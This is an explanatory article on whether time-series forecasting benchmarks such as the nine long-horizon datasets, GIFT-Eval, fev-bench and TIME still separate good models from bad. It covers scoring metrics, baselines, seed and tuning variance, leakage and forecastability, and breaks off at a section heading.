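# Whether time-series forecasting benchmarks are outdated, and how to build ones that measure real predictive skill

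## What a forecasting benchmark consists of and which ones are in use

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually taken at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on a power grid or the weekly count of patients with flu symptoms. Time-series forecasting predicts the quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators, retailers, hospitals and cloud-computing companies use these forecasts to plan. The many forecasting methods range from rules a person can apply by hand to neural networks with millions of parameters.

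A forecasting benchmark is a shared collection of data with rules for comparing forecasting methods on it. Researchers run each method on the same data and measure how far its forecasts are from what actually happened. From about 2021, most machine-learning papers on long forecasts used the same nine public datasets. Larger benchmarks have come out nearly every year since, partly because a growing number of researchers think the old ones no longer show which model forecasts better.

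### The parts of a forecasting task

Suppose a utility has hourly readings of electricity use up to midnight. It gives a model the last 336 readings (two weeks) to predict the next 96 (four days). The 336 past values are the input window, also called the lookback or context. The 96 predicted values are the forecast, and the number of steps predicted, here 96, is the horizon. In symbols, the past values are $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and the forecast is $\hat y_{T+1},\dots,\hat y_{T+H}$, where $H$ is the horizon.

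A univariate series follows one quantity, while a multivariate series follows several at once, such as the consumption of 321 customers. Each quantity is called a variate or channel. Some tasks also include covariates, which are other information that may help, such as a shop's planned promotions or past readings from a related sensor. The forecast may be one number for each future step (a point forecast) or a whole distribution, usually given as a set of quantiles. For example, the outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten.

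TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as one dataset paired with one horizon, and a benchmark as a set of tasks under a common protocol. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) also includes in the task the dates at which forecasts start, the columns to predict, the available covariates and the score. Under either definition, anyone building a benchmark has to choose the datasets, the tasks, the test periods, how to score forecasts, and how to combine the scores into one ranking.

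Developers train a model on the earliest part of the data, tune its settings on a middle part (the validation set) and test it on the last part. A score based on one forecast per series would depend heavily on luck, so evaluators use rolling evaluation: they make a forecast, move the starting point forward, make another, and average the errors. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a neural network for long forecasts, moved the start one step at a time. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) and TIME move it by a whole horizon, so that no test value counts twice. ETTh2, one of the nine standard datasets, has a test part of 2,880 hourly values. At a horizon of 336, one-step rolling gives 2,545 test windows and non-overlapping rolling gives 8. Most of the 2,545 windows are near copies of their neighbours, so they provide much less independent evidence than 2,545 separate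 tests would.

Even the code that feeds windows to a model can change the result. Programs process windows in batches to save time, and many published ones discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. With a batch size of 512, that discards 497 of the 2,545 windows. In *TFB*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the PatchTST network on ETTh2 with incomplete batches discarded, and its error fell from 0.420 at a batch size of 1 to 0.348 at a batch size of 512. Papers in this field often claim progress based on much smaller differences.

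### How to score a forecast

The two commonest scores are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})^2 \qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|$$

Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Both scores depend on the units of the data, so averaging an error in kilowatt-hours with an error in flu cases is meaningless. Users of the nine datasets rescale the data to avoid this. Nixtla, a forecasting company whose software library includes the datasets, says each one is normalized with the mean and standard deviation of its training part. An MSE of 0.25 then corresponds to a typical miss of half a training standard deviation. This alone does not establish whether a forecast is good, because almost any method gets a low MSE on a very regular series.

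Hence the need for a baseline, a simple method that every model should beat. The usual one is seasonal naive, which repeats the last full cycle:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_{T+h-m\lceil h/m\rceil}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the cycle. With hourly data and $m=24$, the forecast for nine o'clock tomorrow is today's value at nine o'clock. With $m=1$, the method repeats the last value and is called "naive".

The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, builds this idea into the score. It divides the model's MAE by the average error that the naive method would have made on the past data:

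$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{\big(|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|\big)/(T-m)}$$

Suppose the history is 10, 12, 11, 13 and $m=1$. Consecutive values differ by 2, 1 and 2, so the average naive error is 5/3. If a model forecasts 13 and 13.5 for the next two values, which turn out to be 14 and 12, its errors are 1 and 1.5. Their mean is 1.25, and dividing that by 5/3 gives 0.75.

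A model can have a MASE below 1 and still do worse than the naive method on the test, because the denominator is the naive method's error on past data. In this example, the naive forecast for both steps is 13, its errors are 1 and 1, and its MASE is 0.6 because the test period was calmer than the past. The naive method's MASE can also exceed 1, since errors usually grow with the horizon while the denominator measures errors only one cycle ahead. Skill instead compares the model with a baseline run on the same test. On one task, it is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's. Here it is 1 − 0.75/0.6 = −0.25, so the model's error was 25 percent larger than that of repeating the last value.

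Over $R$ tasks, with $E_r$ for the model's error on task $r$ and $B_r$ for the baseline's, Shchur and colleagues combine the ratios by their geometric mean:

$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

Each ratio of the model's error to the baseline's is first clipped to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme result cannot dominate the score. The geometric mean lets proportional gains and losses cancel out, so a model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another gets a skill of 0. An ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 would put it 25 percent behind the baseline.

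Forecasts of a whole distribution need another score. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the integrand is 1 between that number and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the absolute error. Evaluators can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on the same scale.

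Most benchmarks compute CRPS approximately, from quantiles. The loss for a forecast $\hat y$ of the quantile at level $q$ is

$$L_q=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ is above the forecast}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if it is below}\end{cases}$$

and its average over all levels between 0 and 1 equals the CRPS. At $q=0.9$, an outcome 10 units above the forecast costs 18 and an outcome 10 units below costs 2. The cheapest place to put the number is therefore the point that only one outcome in ten exceeds, which is what a 0.9 quantile should be. Shchur and colleagues use nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divide the loss by the same historical error as MASE.

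The last rule, for turning scores into a ranking, can change which model comes first. Aksu and colleagues rank all models by CRPS on each of 97 combinations of dataset, sampling rate and horizon, and then average the ranks. In their results for short horizons, the largest version of Chronos, from Amazon, had the lowest CRPS relative to seasonal naive (0.586, against 0.602 for the largest Moirai, from Salesforce), but Moirai had the better average rank (5.40 against 6.27). Average rank reflects how often a model places near the top, but not the size of the differences in score. Shchur and colleagues report skill alongside win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins, and point out that win rates also shift whenever someone adds a new model.

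### Models trained on each dataset, and models trained once

Until a few years ago, nearly every model tested on these benchmarks was fitted to the benchmark's own data. Statistical methods such as ARIMA estimate a few parameters from each series. Developers train neural networks such as Informer and PatchTST from scratch on the training part of each dataset.

A forecasting foundation model is a network that developers train once on a large mixture of series and then apply to new ones. Using it on a series without further training is called zero-shot forecasting. These models are less general than language foundation models because, as *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes, they carry over to new series, lengths and fields of application but only do forecasting. That paper counted 22 such models at leading conferences and journals. In *Beyond Static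 Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of the current ones, including TimesFM 3.0, Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and Toto 2.0.

In the 2024 results of GIFT-Eval, foundation models led at short horizons, while PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, had the best average rank at medium and long ones. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model ranked sixth on the fev-bench leaderboard, which covered 29 methods by September 2026. TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 ranked higher. TabPFN-3.5 placed sixth although it is a general model for tables of data that its developers never tuned on time series.

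Splitting a dataset by date is enough to keep a test fair when a model trains only on the early part of that dataset. Foundation models are pretrained, often on the same public collections that supply the benchmarks, and holding back the last fifth of a dataset achieves nothing if the whole file was in the training data. Shchur and colleagues separate two cases. A model that has trained on the early part of a test series is no longer forecasting zero-shot, and one that has trained on the test part may score well only because it has already seen the answers. They require anyone who submits a pretrained model to report, for each task, whether any part of the dataset was in its training data. They consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark, since nobody can reliably detect the overlap from outside. Others look for data that the models cannot have seen. *Evaluating Accuracy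 and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, compares six foundation models with PatchTST partly on newly collected series.

### From the M competitions to the nine datasets

The oldest benchmarks in use come from the public M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. The first had 1,001 series, the third (M3, 2000) had 3,003 and the fourth (M4, 2018) had 100,000. Most of the series are short business and economic records. In M4, 95,000 of the series are yearly, quarterly or monthly, with short forecast horizons of 6 years, 8 quarters and 18 months respectively. M5, which finished in 2020, used retail sales. The contests added scale and a common set of rules, and they remain the main reference for short univariate forecasts.

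Early deep-learning papers each tested on four to six datasets of their own choosing, under their own protocols, according to Qiao and colleagues. One of them, *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), published cleaned versions of its datasets, including Traffic, Electricity and Exchange-Rate, and forecast at most 24 steps ahead. The Informer paper then added the ETT data, two years of readings from electricity transformers in China, and extended horizons to 720 steps and beyond. Together with a weather set and a flu set, these became the nine long-horizon datasets. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used all nine, and *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) calls them the de facto standard for long forecasts.

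| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Time steps | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of two transformers in China, 2016–2018 | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same two transformers | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
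| Weather | 21 measurements at one station in Jena, Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

Some recent papers misreport these figures, so they are worth checking before reuse. Zeng and colleagues and Saqur and colleagues both list the ETTm data in their tables as 5-minute readings, although an appendix in the first paper and a figure in the second give 15 minutes. The Informer paper, which introduced the data, also gives 15 minutes, and this fits the lengths of the series, since ETTm's 69,680 steps are exactly four times the 17,420 in the hourly ETTh data. As a result of the error, Zeng and colleagues describe an input window of 288 ETTm steps as 24 hours, when it is three days. The "Weather" set in the Informer paper covers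 nearly 1,600 places in the United States from 2010 to 2013 and is unrelated to the Jena data in the table.

The nine datasets come from only seven sources, because all four ETT sets come from just two transformers, according to the dataset card on the hosting site Hugging Face. Papers normally test four horizons on each dataset (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24 to 60 weeks for ILI), which makes 36 tasks. Some of these tasks have very little test data. The ILI test set is usually the last 20 percent of the series, about 193 weeks, which has room for only three non-overlapping 60-week forecasts.

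### The broader collections since 2021

*Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021) brought together a broad collection of 20 datasets of related series and 6 very long single series, in 50 versions, with results for standard methods on eight error measures. Older archives held mostly unrelated series, but the winners of M4 and M5 had used global models, which learn one set of parameters across many series and work best when those series are related, like the sales of all the products in one store. Later benchmarks take much of their data from this archive or from the nine datasets.

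TFB (Qiu et al., 2024) runs classical and recent methods through the same code on 8,068 univariate series and 25 multivariate datasets from ten fields. Qiu and colleagues found that existing multivariate benchmarks left out statistical methods and mostly used traffic or electricity datasets. On one stock-market dataset, vector autoregression, which long predates deep learning, had a lower error than every recent neural network they tested.

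GIFT-Eval, released later that year, was built for foundation models. Its 23 datasets contain about 144,000 series, recorded at intervals from ten seconds to a year, and it scores forecast distributions as well as single-number forecasts. Its main novelty was a separate training collection of about 230 billion data points that doesn't overlap with the test data. Aksu and colleagues needed this collection themselves because the published versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had been trained on parts of the test data. TSFM-Bench (2025) has a narrower aim. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, describes it as 21 multivariate datasets, scored by MSE and MAE, with standard procedures for splitting and normalizing the data and for giving models a small sample to adapt to.

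fev-bench, by Shchur and colleagues, includes covariates in 46 of its 100 tasks, whereas earlier general benchmarks had left them out. Each dataset has one horizon, such as 168 hours for energy demand, while GIFT-Eval often uses three. Shchur and colleagues also resample the tasks at random to check whether one model still beats another on a different mix. TIME, published in 2026, has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and 98 tasks with horizons chosen to suit each application. The sizes of these benchmarks are hard to compare because authors count differently. Shchur and colleagues count 55 datasets in GIFT-Eval, not 23, and 50 tasks in TIME, not 98. Live benchmarks, which score forecasts on data that keep arriving, have also begun to appear, including *LiveHouse-TS* (2026).

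### The charges against the established benchmarks

Critics say the established benchmarks are saturated, resemble real problems poorly, and suffer from leakage. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. Saqur and colleagues complain that new models win acceptance with tiny reductions in MSE on the nine datasets, while old statistical methods often do as well or better. Zeng and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a one-layer linear model beat the more complex networks of the time on those datasets. Qiao and colleagues say progress on GIFT-Eval is levelling off too. Progress may level off because the benchmark can no longer separate models, or because the models are close to the limit on how well the data can be predicted, known as its forecastability.

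Some critics say that benchmarks poorly resemble real forecasting problems, so a good score may not carry over to them. Saqur and colleagues argue that strong daily and weekly cycles dominate the standard series, so a model can do well by learning to repeat them. Qiao and colleagues object to using the same horizons for every dataset, since 720 steps is five days of the Weather data but about two years of exchange rates, and few people need both. A benchmark with these flaws could still rank models correctly for the narrow kind of series it contains.

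Leakage would make even that ranking suspect. It is direct if a model's training mixture included the test data or an altered copy of them, and indirect if the mixture included other series from the test period that were correlated with the test series. Zhang and colleagues add that leakage can also happen slowly, without any training on the test data, because when hundreds of papers report results on the same fixed test set, developers keep the designs that happen to do well on it.

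Most of the people who make these criticisms have proposed a benchmark of their own, and several also have a competing forecasting model. Amazon researchers built the benchmark fev-bench and the model Chronos, and Salesforce researchers built the benchmark GIFT-Eval and the model Moirai. The TIME paper discloses that two of its authors work at Datadog, which makes the model Toto.

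## Testing whether a benchmark can still separate better models from worse ones

Every leaderboard has a model in first place, even when the order is mostly luck. To find out whether a benchmark is saturated, an evaluator can do four things:

1. Run cheap baselines and count how many published models beat them.
2. Work out how much the models of the past year or two have gained.
3. Rerun one model with other random seeds and settings, and see whether its score moves by more than those gains.
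4. Ask how low the error could go on these data with a perfect model.

Baselines and reruns require only computing time. But nobody knows the lowest possible error for a real series, so a plateau in the scores is difficult to interpret.

### Cheap baselines on the nine datasets

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2022. Most new long-horizon models were then transformers, neural networks that learn how much weight to give each part of the input when processing every other part. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that the transformer papers had compared their models only with methods that forecast one step, treat that forecast as an observation and go on to the next step, so that errors build up over hundreds of steps. Most of the transformers forecast the whole horizon at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the advantage came from this difference, so they wrote the simplest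 model that also forecasts the whole horizon at once:

$$\hat{\mathbf y}=W\mathbf x$$

Here $\mathbf x$ holds the last $L$ values of one channel, $\hat{\mathbf y}$ holds the next $H$ values, and $W$ is an $H\times L$ matrix of weights, so each forecast value is a weighted sum of past values. With 336 past values and a horizon of 96, the matrix has 32,256 weights. The model uses the same weights for every channel and ignores connections between channels. One variant, NLinear, subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series shifts. Another, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and fits a linear layer to each.

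On all nine datasets, the best of these linear models had a lower error than the best of four transformers, usually by 20 to 50 percent. Repeating the last value did worse than the transformers on data with strong cycles, such as Electricity, but on Exchange-Rate its error was about 45 percent lower than theirs. When Zeng and colleagues lengthened the input window, the linear models improved markedly while the transformers stayed level or got worse. When they replaced the transformers' usual 96 input values with the 96 just before them, the error on the same 720 future steps rose only slightly. The transformers apparently used little more than the general shape of the cycles, which is much the same in both windows.

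The datasets could still separate models in 2022, as the gap of 20 to 50 percent shows, but the transformer papers had left out the better model. Saturation became plausible later, when new networks closed the gap and very small models performed about as well as those networks. SparseTSF, from 2024, has fewer than 1,000 parameters. For hourly data with a daily cycle, it splits the input into 24 shorter series, one for each hour of the day, and forecasts all of them with the same small linear layer. To forecast 30 days from the previous 30, this layer maps 30 values to 30 values, which takes 900 weights. The one-layer model of Zeng and colleagues would need 518,400.

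Saqur and colleagues use SparseTSF to explain why they think the standard data are easy. They treat a series as the sum of a part that repeats exactly, $P(t)=P(t+w)$, and a slower trend, $T(t)$. A model that handles the repeating part separately only has to learn the trend, and a tiny network can do that. The method depends on a strong cycle that continues unchanged into the test period. As evidence of such a cycle, they plot the autocorrelation of the ETT data, which is the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, and report peaks at one day in both the training and test parts. But in their plots for the training part of ETTh1, the main period is 24 hours for only three of the seven channels, and 9, 10, 16 and 22 hours for the others.

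Their comparison with classical methods is stronger evidence. They collected published errors on the four ETT datasets at four horizons each and set them beside autoregression, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones and dates from 1951. Auto-AR is a version that chooses its own settings. Averaging the 16 errors for each model gives:

| Model | Year | Average MSE on the 16 ETT tasks |
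|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 2021 | 0.465 |
| FEDformer | 2022 | 0.422 |
| DLinear, as first published | 2023 | 0.370 |
| iTransformer | 2024 | 0.384 |
| TimeMixer++ | 2025 | 0.349 |
| Auto-AR | 2008 | 0.336 |
| TTM, a small pretrained model | 2024 | 0.332 |

Over four years, networks designed for these data cut the average error by a quarter but still did worse than Auto-AR, which had a lower error than TimeMixer++ on 14 of the 16 tasks. But the scores don't all come from the same protocol. Saqur and colleagues copied the specialised networks' scores from the TimeMixer++ paper and the foundation models' scores from another paper, and reran only SparseTSF and DLinear themselves, so part of the gap may come from different input windows.

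Saqur and colleagues want researchers to retire the standard datasets or add many others that have sudden breaks, changing volatility and relationships that shift over time. They also want every paper on a deep-learning model to include classical baselines suited to the data. The ETT results are good grounds for requiring the baselines but weaker grounds for retiring the data, because TTM beat Auto-AR on 11 of the 16 tasks, though by only 1.3 percent on average, and nobody has shown that 0.33 is the limit. Saqur and colleagues also consider the view that large pretrained models learn general patterns that carry over to forecasting, but reply that such models still have to beat simple methods in careful tests.

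The newest linear models are still competitive. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) systematically tuned linear forecasters, including how much of the input to use for normalization, and beat transformers and other networks on six of eight benchmarks. Yet many researchers still choose weak comparisons. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (May 2026) tests a new model on eight of the nine standard datasets and a solar power dataset, against six more complex networks and DLinear, but includes no naive or autoregressive baseline.

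### Recent gains against the variation from seeds and settings

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) illustrates how small the gains have become with the scores of three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1 at a horizon of 96, their MSEs are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. At every horizon on ETTm1, method A has the lowest MSE but method B has the lowest MAE. Method B also has the lowest MSE on ETTm2. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has truly improved when a model cuts the MSE by 0.003. Cutting it from 0.311 to 0.308 reduces the typical error, measured as the square root of the MSE, from 0.558 to 0.555 of a training standard deviation.

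Published scores for the same model differ by far more than that. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 720, DLinear's MSE is 0.605 in the original paper, 0.839 in the TimeMixer++ paper and 0.743 in the rerun by Saqur and colleagues. SparseTSF's published MSE on the same task is 0.307, but their rerun gave 0.383. The choice of which published DLinear score to quote can therefore increase a new model's reported advantage more than a year of work on the model.

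A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with slightly different errors. If two models each have a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds and a researcher runs each model three times, the standard error of the difference between their average errors is $\sqrt{0.004^2/3+0.004^2/3}\approx 0.0033$. A gain of 0.003 is smaller than this standard error, so it could easily be due to the choice of seeds. Running more seeds would shrink the standard error but not remove the much larger effect of settings.

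The most thorough study of that effect is *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), by Brigato, Morand and colleagues. They compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They found that slight changes in the experimental setup or the error measure were enough to overturn the common belief that each new model improves on the last. An earlier version from February 2025, *Position: There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, covered five published models and more than 3,500 networks, and its results show how the winner changes.

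Tuning can change how models compare. Library code often gives every model an input window of 96 for fairness, and Abdelmalak (2025) notes in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* that most methods compare performance at that length. Zeng and colleagues had warned that DLinear underfits with windows shorter than 336, so a shared window of 96 puts it at a disadvantage. On the Weather data at a horizon of 96, the 2025 version of Brigato and colleagues' paper reports that tuning cut DLinear's MSE by 15 percent, from 0.198 with shared settings to 0.168. TimeMixer ranked first throughout its own paper, but when Brigato and colleagues built on that paper's hyperparameter search, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally well.

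The choice of models to compare can also change which one ranks first. In the full results, TimeXer would be the best model if iTransformer were left out. Brigato and colleagues found that papers on recent "champions" rarely include N-BEATS, an older network that ranked in the top three in one large comparison.

The way of averaging matters just as much. To demonstrate this, Brigato and colleagues built a model of their own, iPatch, by combining parts of iTransformer and PatchTST, and reported it the way most papers report a new model:

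| Model | Average MSE | Average MAE | Average rank over 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.494 | 3.71 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.476 | 3.50 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.426 | 3.71 |
| TimeMixer | 2408 | 2.675 | 3.57 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.470 | 3.43 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 0.431 | 3.07 |

iTransformer has the best average error and shares the worst average rank. TimeMixer's average MSE of 2408 must come from a disastrous failure on at least one dataset, since its rank is ordinary. iPatch has the best rank and the second-best errors, which would be enough for many papers to announce a new state of the art.

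Brigato and colleagues then applied the Friedman test, which asks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With $N$ datasets, $k$ models and average ranks $R_j$, its statistic is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If all six models were equally good, each would have an average rank near 3.5 and the statistic would be small. The ranks in the table give a value of 1.14. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large 95 percent of the time, and significance at the usual 5 percent level would require a value above 11.

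They also compared the models two at a time with the sign test, which counts on how many datasets one model beats the other. Only iPatch and iTransformer stood out as a pair. iPatch won on 11 of 14 datasets, which they report as significant with a p-value of 0.05. An exact two-sided calculation gives 0.057, and because the six models form 15 pairs, chance alone would produce about one result this lopsided. The evidence that iPatch reliably improves on its predecessor is therefore weaker than they suggest.

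The lack of a significant winner doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because a test on 14 datasets can detect only large differences. Under the usual follow-up to the Friedman test with six models, two models' average ranks must differ by about two places for the difference to be significant, and the largest gap in the table is 0.64. Differences are even harder to detect on the nine standard datasets. If each of their seven independent sources counts once, a model has to win on all seven to pass a two-sided sign test at the 5 percent level, because six wins give a p-value of 0.125.

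On most of the 14 datasets, the differences in error between models were far smaller than the differences between datasets. Brigato and colleagues found substantial differences between models on only two, BenzeneConcentration and MotorImagery, and they recommend looking for more datasets like these. Benchmark builders who follow this advice should check why the models differ. If some networks fail to train on a dataset, as TimeMixer may have on at least one of the 14, the scores will spread widely without showing much about forecasting skill.

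### How low the error could go

If baselines match the leaders and gains are smaller than the noise, a benchmark no longer separates the models people submit to it. This may be because the models are close to the best possible forecast, because they all share the same weakness, or because the scores are too noisy to show a real difference. Raw error can be misleading here, as a calculation on an artificial series shows.

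Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The variance $V$ of the series must satisfy $V=0.81V+\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2=0.19V$. A perfect model knows the coefficient and the current value, but it cannot know the next piece of noise. Its squared error one step ahead is therefore 19 percent of the variance. Further ahead, the unknown noise accumulates:

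$$E_h=\sigma^2\left(1+0.81+\dots+0.81^{\,h-1}\right)=\left(1-0.81^{\,h}\right)V$$

At ten steps, the perfect model's error is about 88 percent of the variance. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 100 percent, so the perfect model looks mediocre.

The problem gets worse at the long horizons that standard benchmarks use. Averaged over 96 steps, the perfect model's error is 0.956 of the variance, compared with 0.965 for a model that wrongly takes the coefficient to be 0.8 and 1 for always predicting the mean. The perfect model is therefore only 0.044 better than predicting the mean, and only 0.009 better than the badly mistaken model. One step ahead, the same mistake raises the error by 5 percent, from 0.19 to 0.20. A long horizon can thus saturate a benchmark as soon as it is released. A gain in the third decimal place can also be real, although an evaluator would need a very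 long test period to confirm it.

Comparing the model with a baseline helps only partly. Repeating the last value has an expected squared error of $2(1-0.9^h)V$, which is 0.20 of the variance one step ahead and 1.30 ten steps ahead. On squared error, the perfect model's skill against this baseline is 5 percent at one step and 33 percent at ten. A low skill score may therefore come from a poor model or from a baseline that is already nearly perfect. For example, if each day's exchange rate is the previous day's plus unpredictable noise, repeating the last value is the best possible forecast. *PAX-TS* (2025) reports that none of its tested models did considerably better than the naive forecast on the Covid, Exchange Rate and Illness datasets, and interprets this as a sign of how difficult multivariate forecasting is. The result may equally mean that the naive forecast is already close to the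 best possible, in which case these datasets add only noise to a ranking.

The shape of a forecast is not enough to judge a model either. Qiao and colleagues observe that foundation models tend to forecast nearly flat lines for series with large variations, and that these lines can score well. They warn that the scores cannot show whether a model has learned the pattern in the series or is only predicting a safe average. For the artificial series above, a nearly flat line is the correct forecast far ahead, because the influence of the current value shrinks by a tenth at every step.

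For real data, the best error so far shows only that the lowest achievable error is no higher. If a later model does clearly better, there was room for improvement, but many failed attempts to do better are weak evidence that there is none. Artificial series with a known lowest achievable error can test the evaluation itself. If a benchmark's horizons and test lengths cannot separate a perfect model from an incorrect one on such a series, they are unlikely to do so on a real series that behaves similarly.

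### The slowdown on GIFT-Eval and the test on fresh data

GIFT-Eval covers much broader data than the nine datasets, but according to Qiao and colleagues, gains there have visibly slowed too. They point out that forecasting has no reference for what is possible, as human performance provides for language tasks. Researchers can therefore judge a forecasting benchmark only by how models' scores move relative to one another. As gains shrink, it gets harder to tell whether they come from better modelling or from noise, details of the code or peculiarities of the data.

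Qiao and colleagues' own benchmark, TIME, offers a way to check this because it uses datasets that established benchmarks had rarely or never used. If developers had only been fitting their models to the quirks of those benchmarks, newer versions should do no better on TIME than older ones. Qiao and colleagues ran 12 foundation models on TIME's 98 tasks without any tuning. The table shows the three families with more than one version. Each score is a ratio to seasonal naive's, so lower is better and 1 means no better than seasonal naive.

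| Model | Released | Longest input | MASE ratio | CRPS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0 | May 2024 | 512 | 0.788 | 0.689 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | December 2024 | 2,048 | 0.718 | 0.620 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | October 2025 | 4,096 | 0.669 | 0.567 |
| Moirai 1.1 | June 2024 | 4,000 | 0.826 | 0.666 |
| Moirai 2.0 | August 2025 | 4,000 | 0.703 | 0.588 |
| Chronos-Bolt | November 2024 | 2,048 | 0.733 | 0.620 |
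| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 8,192 | 0.662 | 0.556 |

Every newer version beat its direct predecessor on both measures, by 7 to 15 percent. Qiao and colleagues conclude that recent advances are genuine improvements and not overfitting to established benchmarks. They add that the newest models' lead confirms that TIME is a sound benchmark. But if the new models' wins are used to show that the benchmark is sound, they cannot also be independent proof that the models are better, so the claim of real progress needs other evidence.

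Longer input windows explain some of the gain. TimesFM's input limit grew eightfold between versions 1.0 and 2.5, and Chronos's grew fourfold. Users benefit because a model that sees more history can find longer cycles, but this gain is weak evidence that the model handles the same history better. Moirai provides clearer evidence of that, because its MASE ratio fell by 15 percent even though its input limit stayed at 4,000 steps and its size fell from 91 million parameters to 11 million.

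The makeup of the benchmark could also have tilted the comparison. Of the 98 tasks, 39 use data from a single Australian ocean-monitoring system, at several sampling rates and horizons, so the tasks are far from 98 independent tests. Qiao and colleagues also averaged over individual variates, about seven in ten of which record processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The newer versions won under this weighting as well, both on series with strong trends and on series with weak ones, so their advantage is unlikely to come from either data source alone.

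Leakage is harder to rule out. Many of TIME's datasets had been public for years when the newest models came out, including an online shop's sales from 2009 to 2011 and American commodity production, mostly from the first half of the twentieth century. Only a few, including oil prices and unemployment claims, run into September 2025 or later. Developers of a newer model have had more time to add public data to its training mixture, so any leakage would tend to favour the newer version, which is also the one that won. Choosing datasets that earlier benchmarks had seldom used lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

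On balance, the comparison is good evidence that the developers' gains carry over to other data. Progress on TIME slowed as well, so the comparison doesn't show that GIFT-Eval caused the slowdown. The best MASE ratio among the 12 models fell from 0.788 in May 2024 to 0.718 that December, 0.683 in May 2025 and 0.662 in October 2025. That is a drop of 9 percent in seven months, then 5 percent in five months and 3 percent in the next five. The comparison ends before TimesFM-3, Toto-2.0 and TiRex-2, which may have changed the trend. Up to that point, the slowdown seems to come from the models or the limits of the data, and at most partly from an ageing benchmark.

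TIME still separates models, especially on variates with strong seasonal cycles, where the MASE ratios of the 12 models ranged from 0.565 to 0.846. On variates with weak cycles, they ranged only from 0.654 to 0.732. This counts against Saqur and colleagues' argument that strong cycles make a dataset uninformative. A model trained on the early part of a dataset has thousands of examples from which to learn its daily cycle, but a foundation model has to recognize the cycle from the input window alone, and the 12 models differed greatly in how well they did so. Dropping strongly seasonal series from a benchmark for foundation models would therefore remove the data that separate them best.

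## Judging whether the test series resemble real forecasting problems

A benchmark can separate good models from bad ones on problems that nobody needs to solve. People who choose a model from a leaderboard assume that the test series are like the ones they need to forecast. Researchers call a benchmark representative when its series are like real ones, but they variously mean that it resembles a field of application, contains the right mix of temporal patterns, or matches the decisions that forecasts inform. A dataset can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

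### What "representative" can mean

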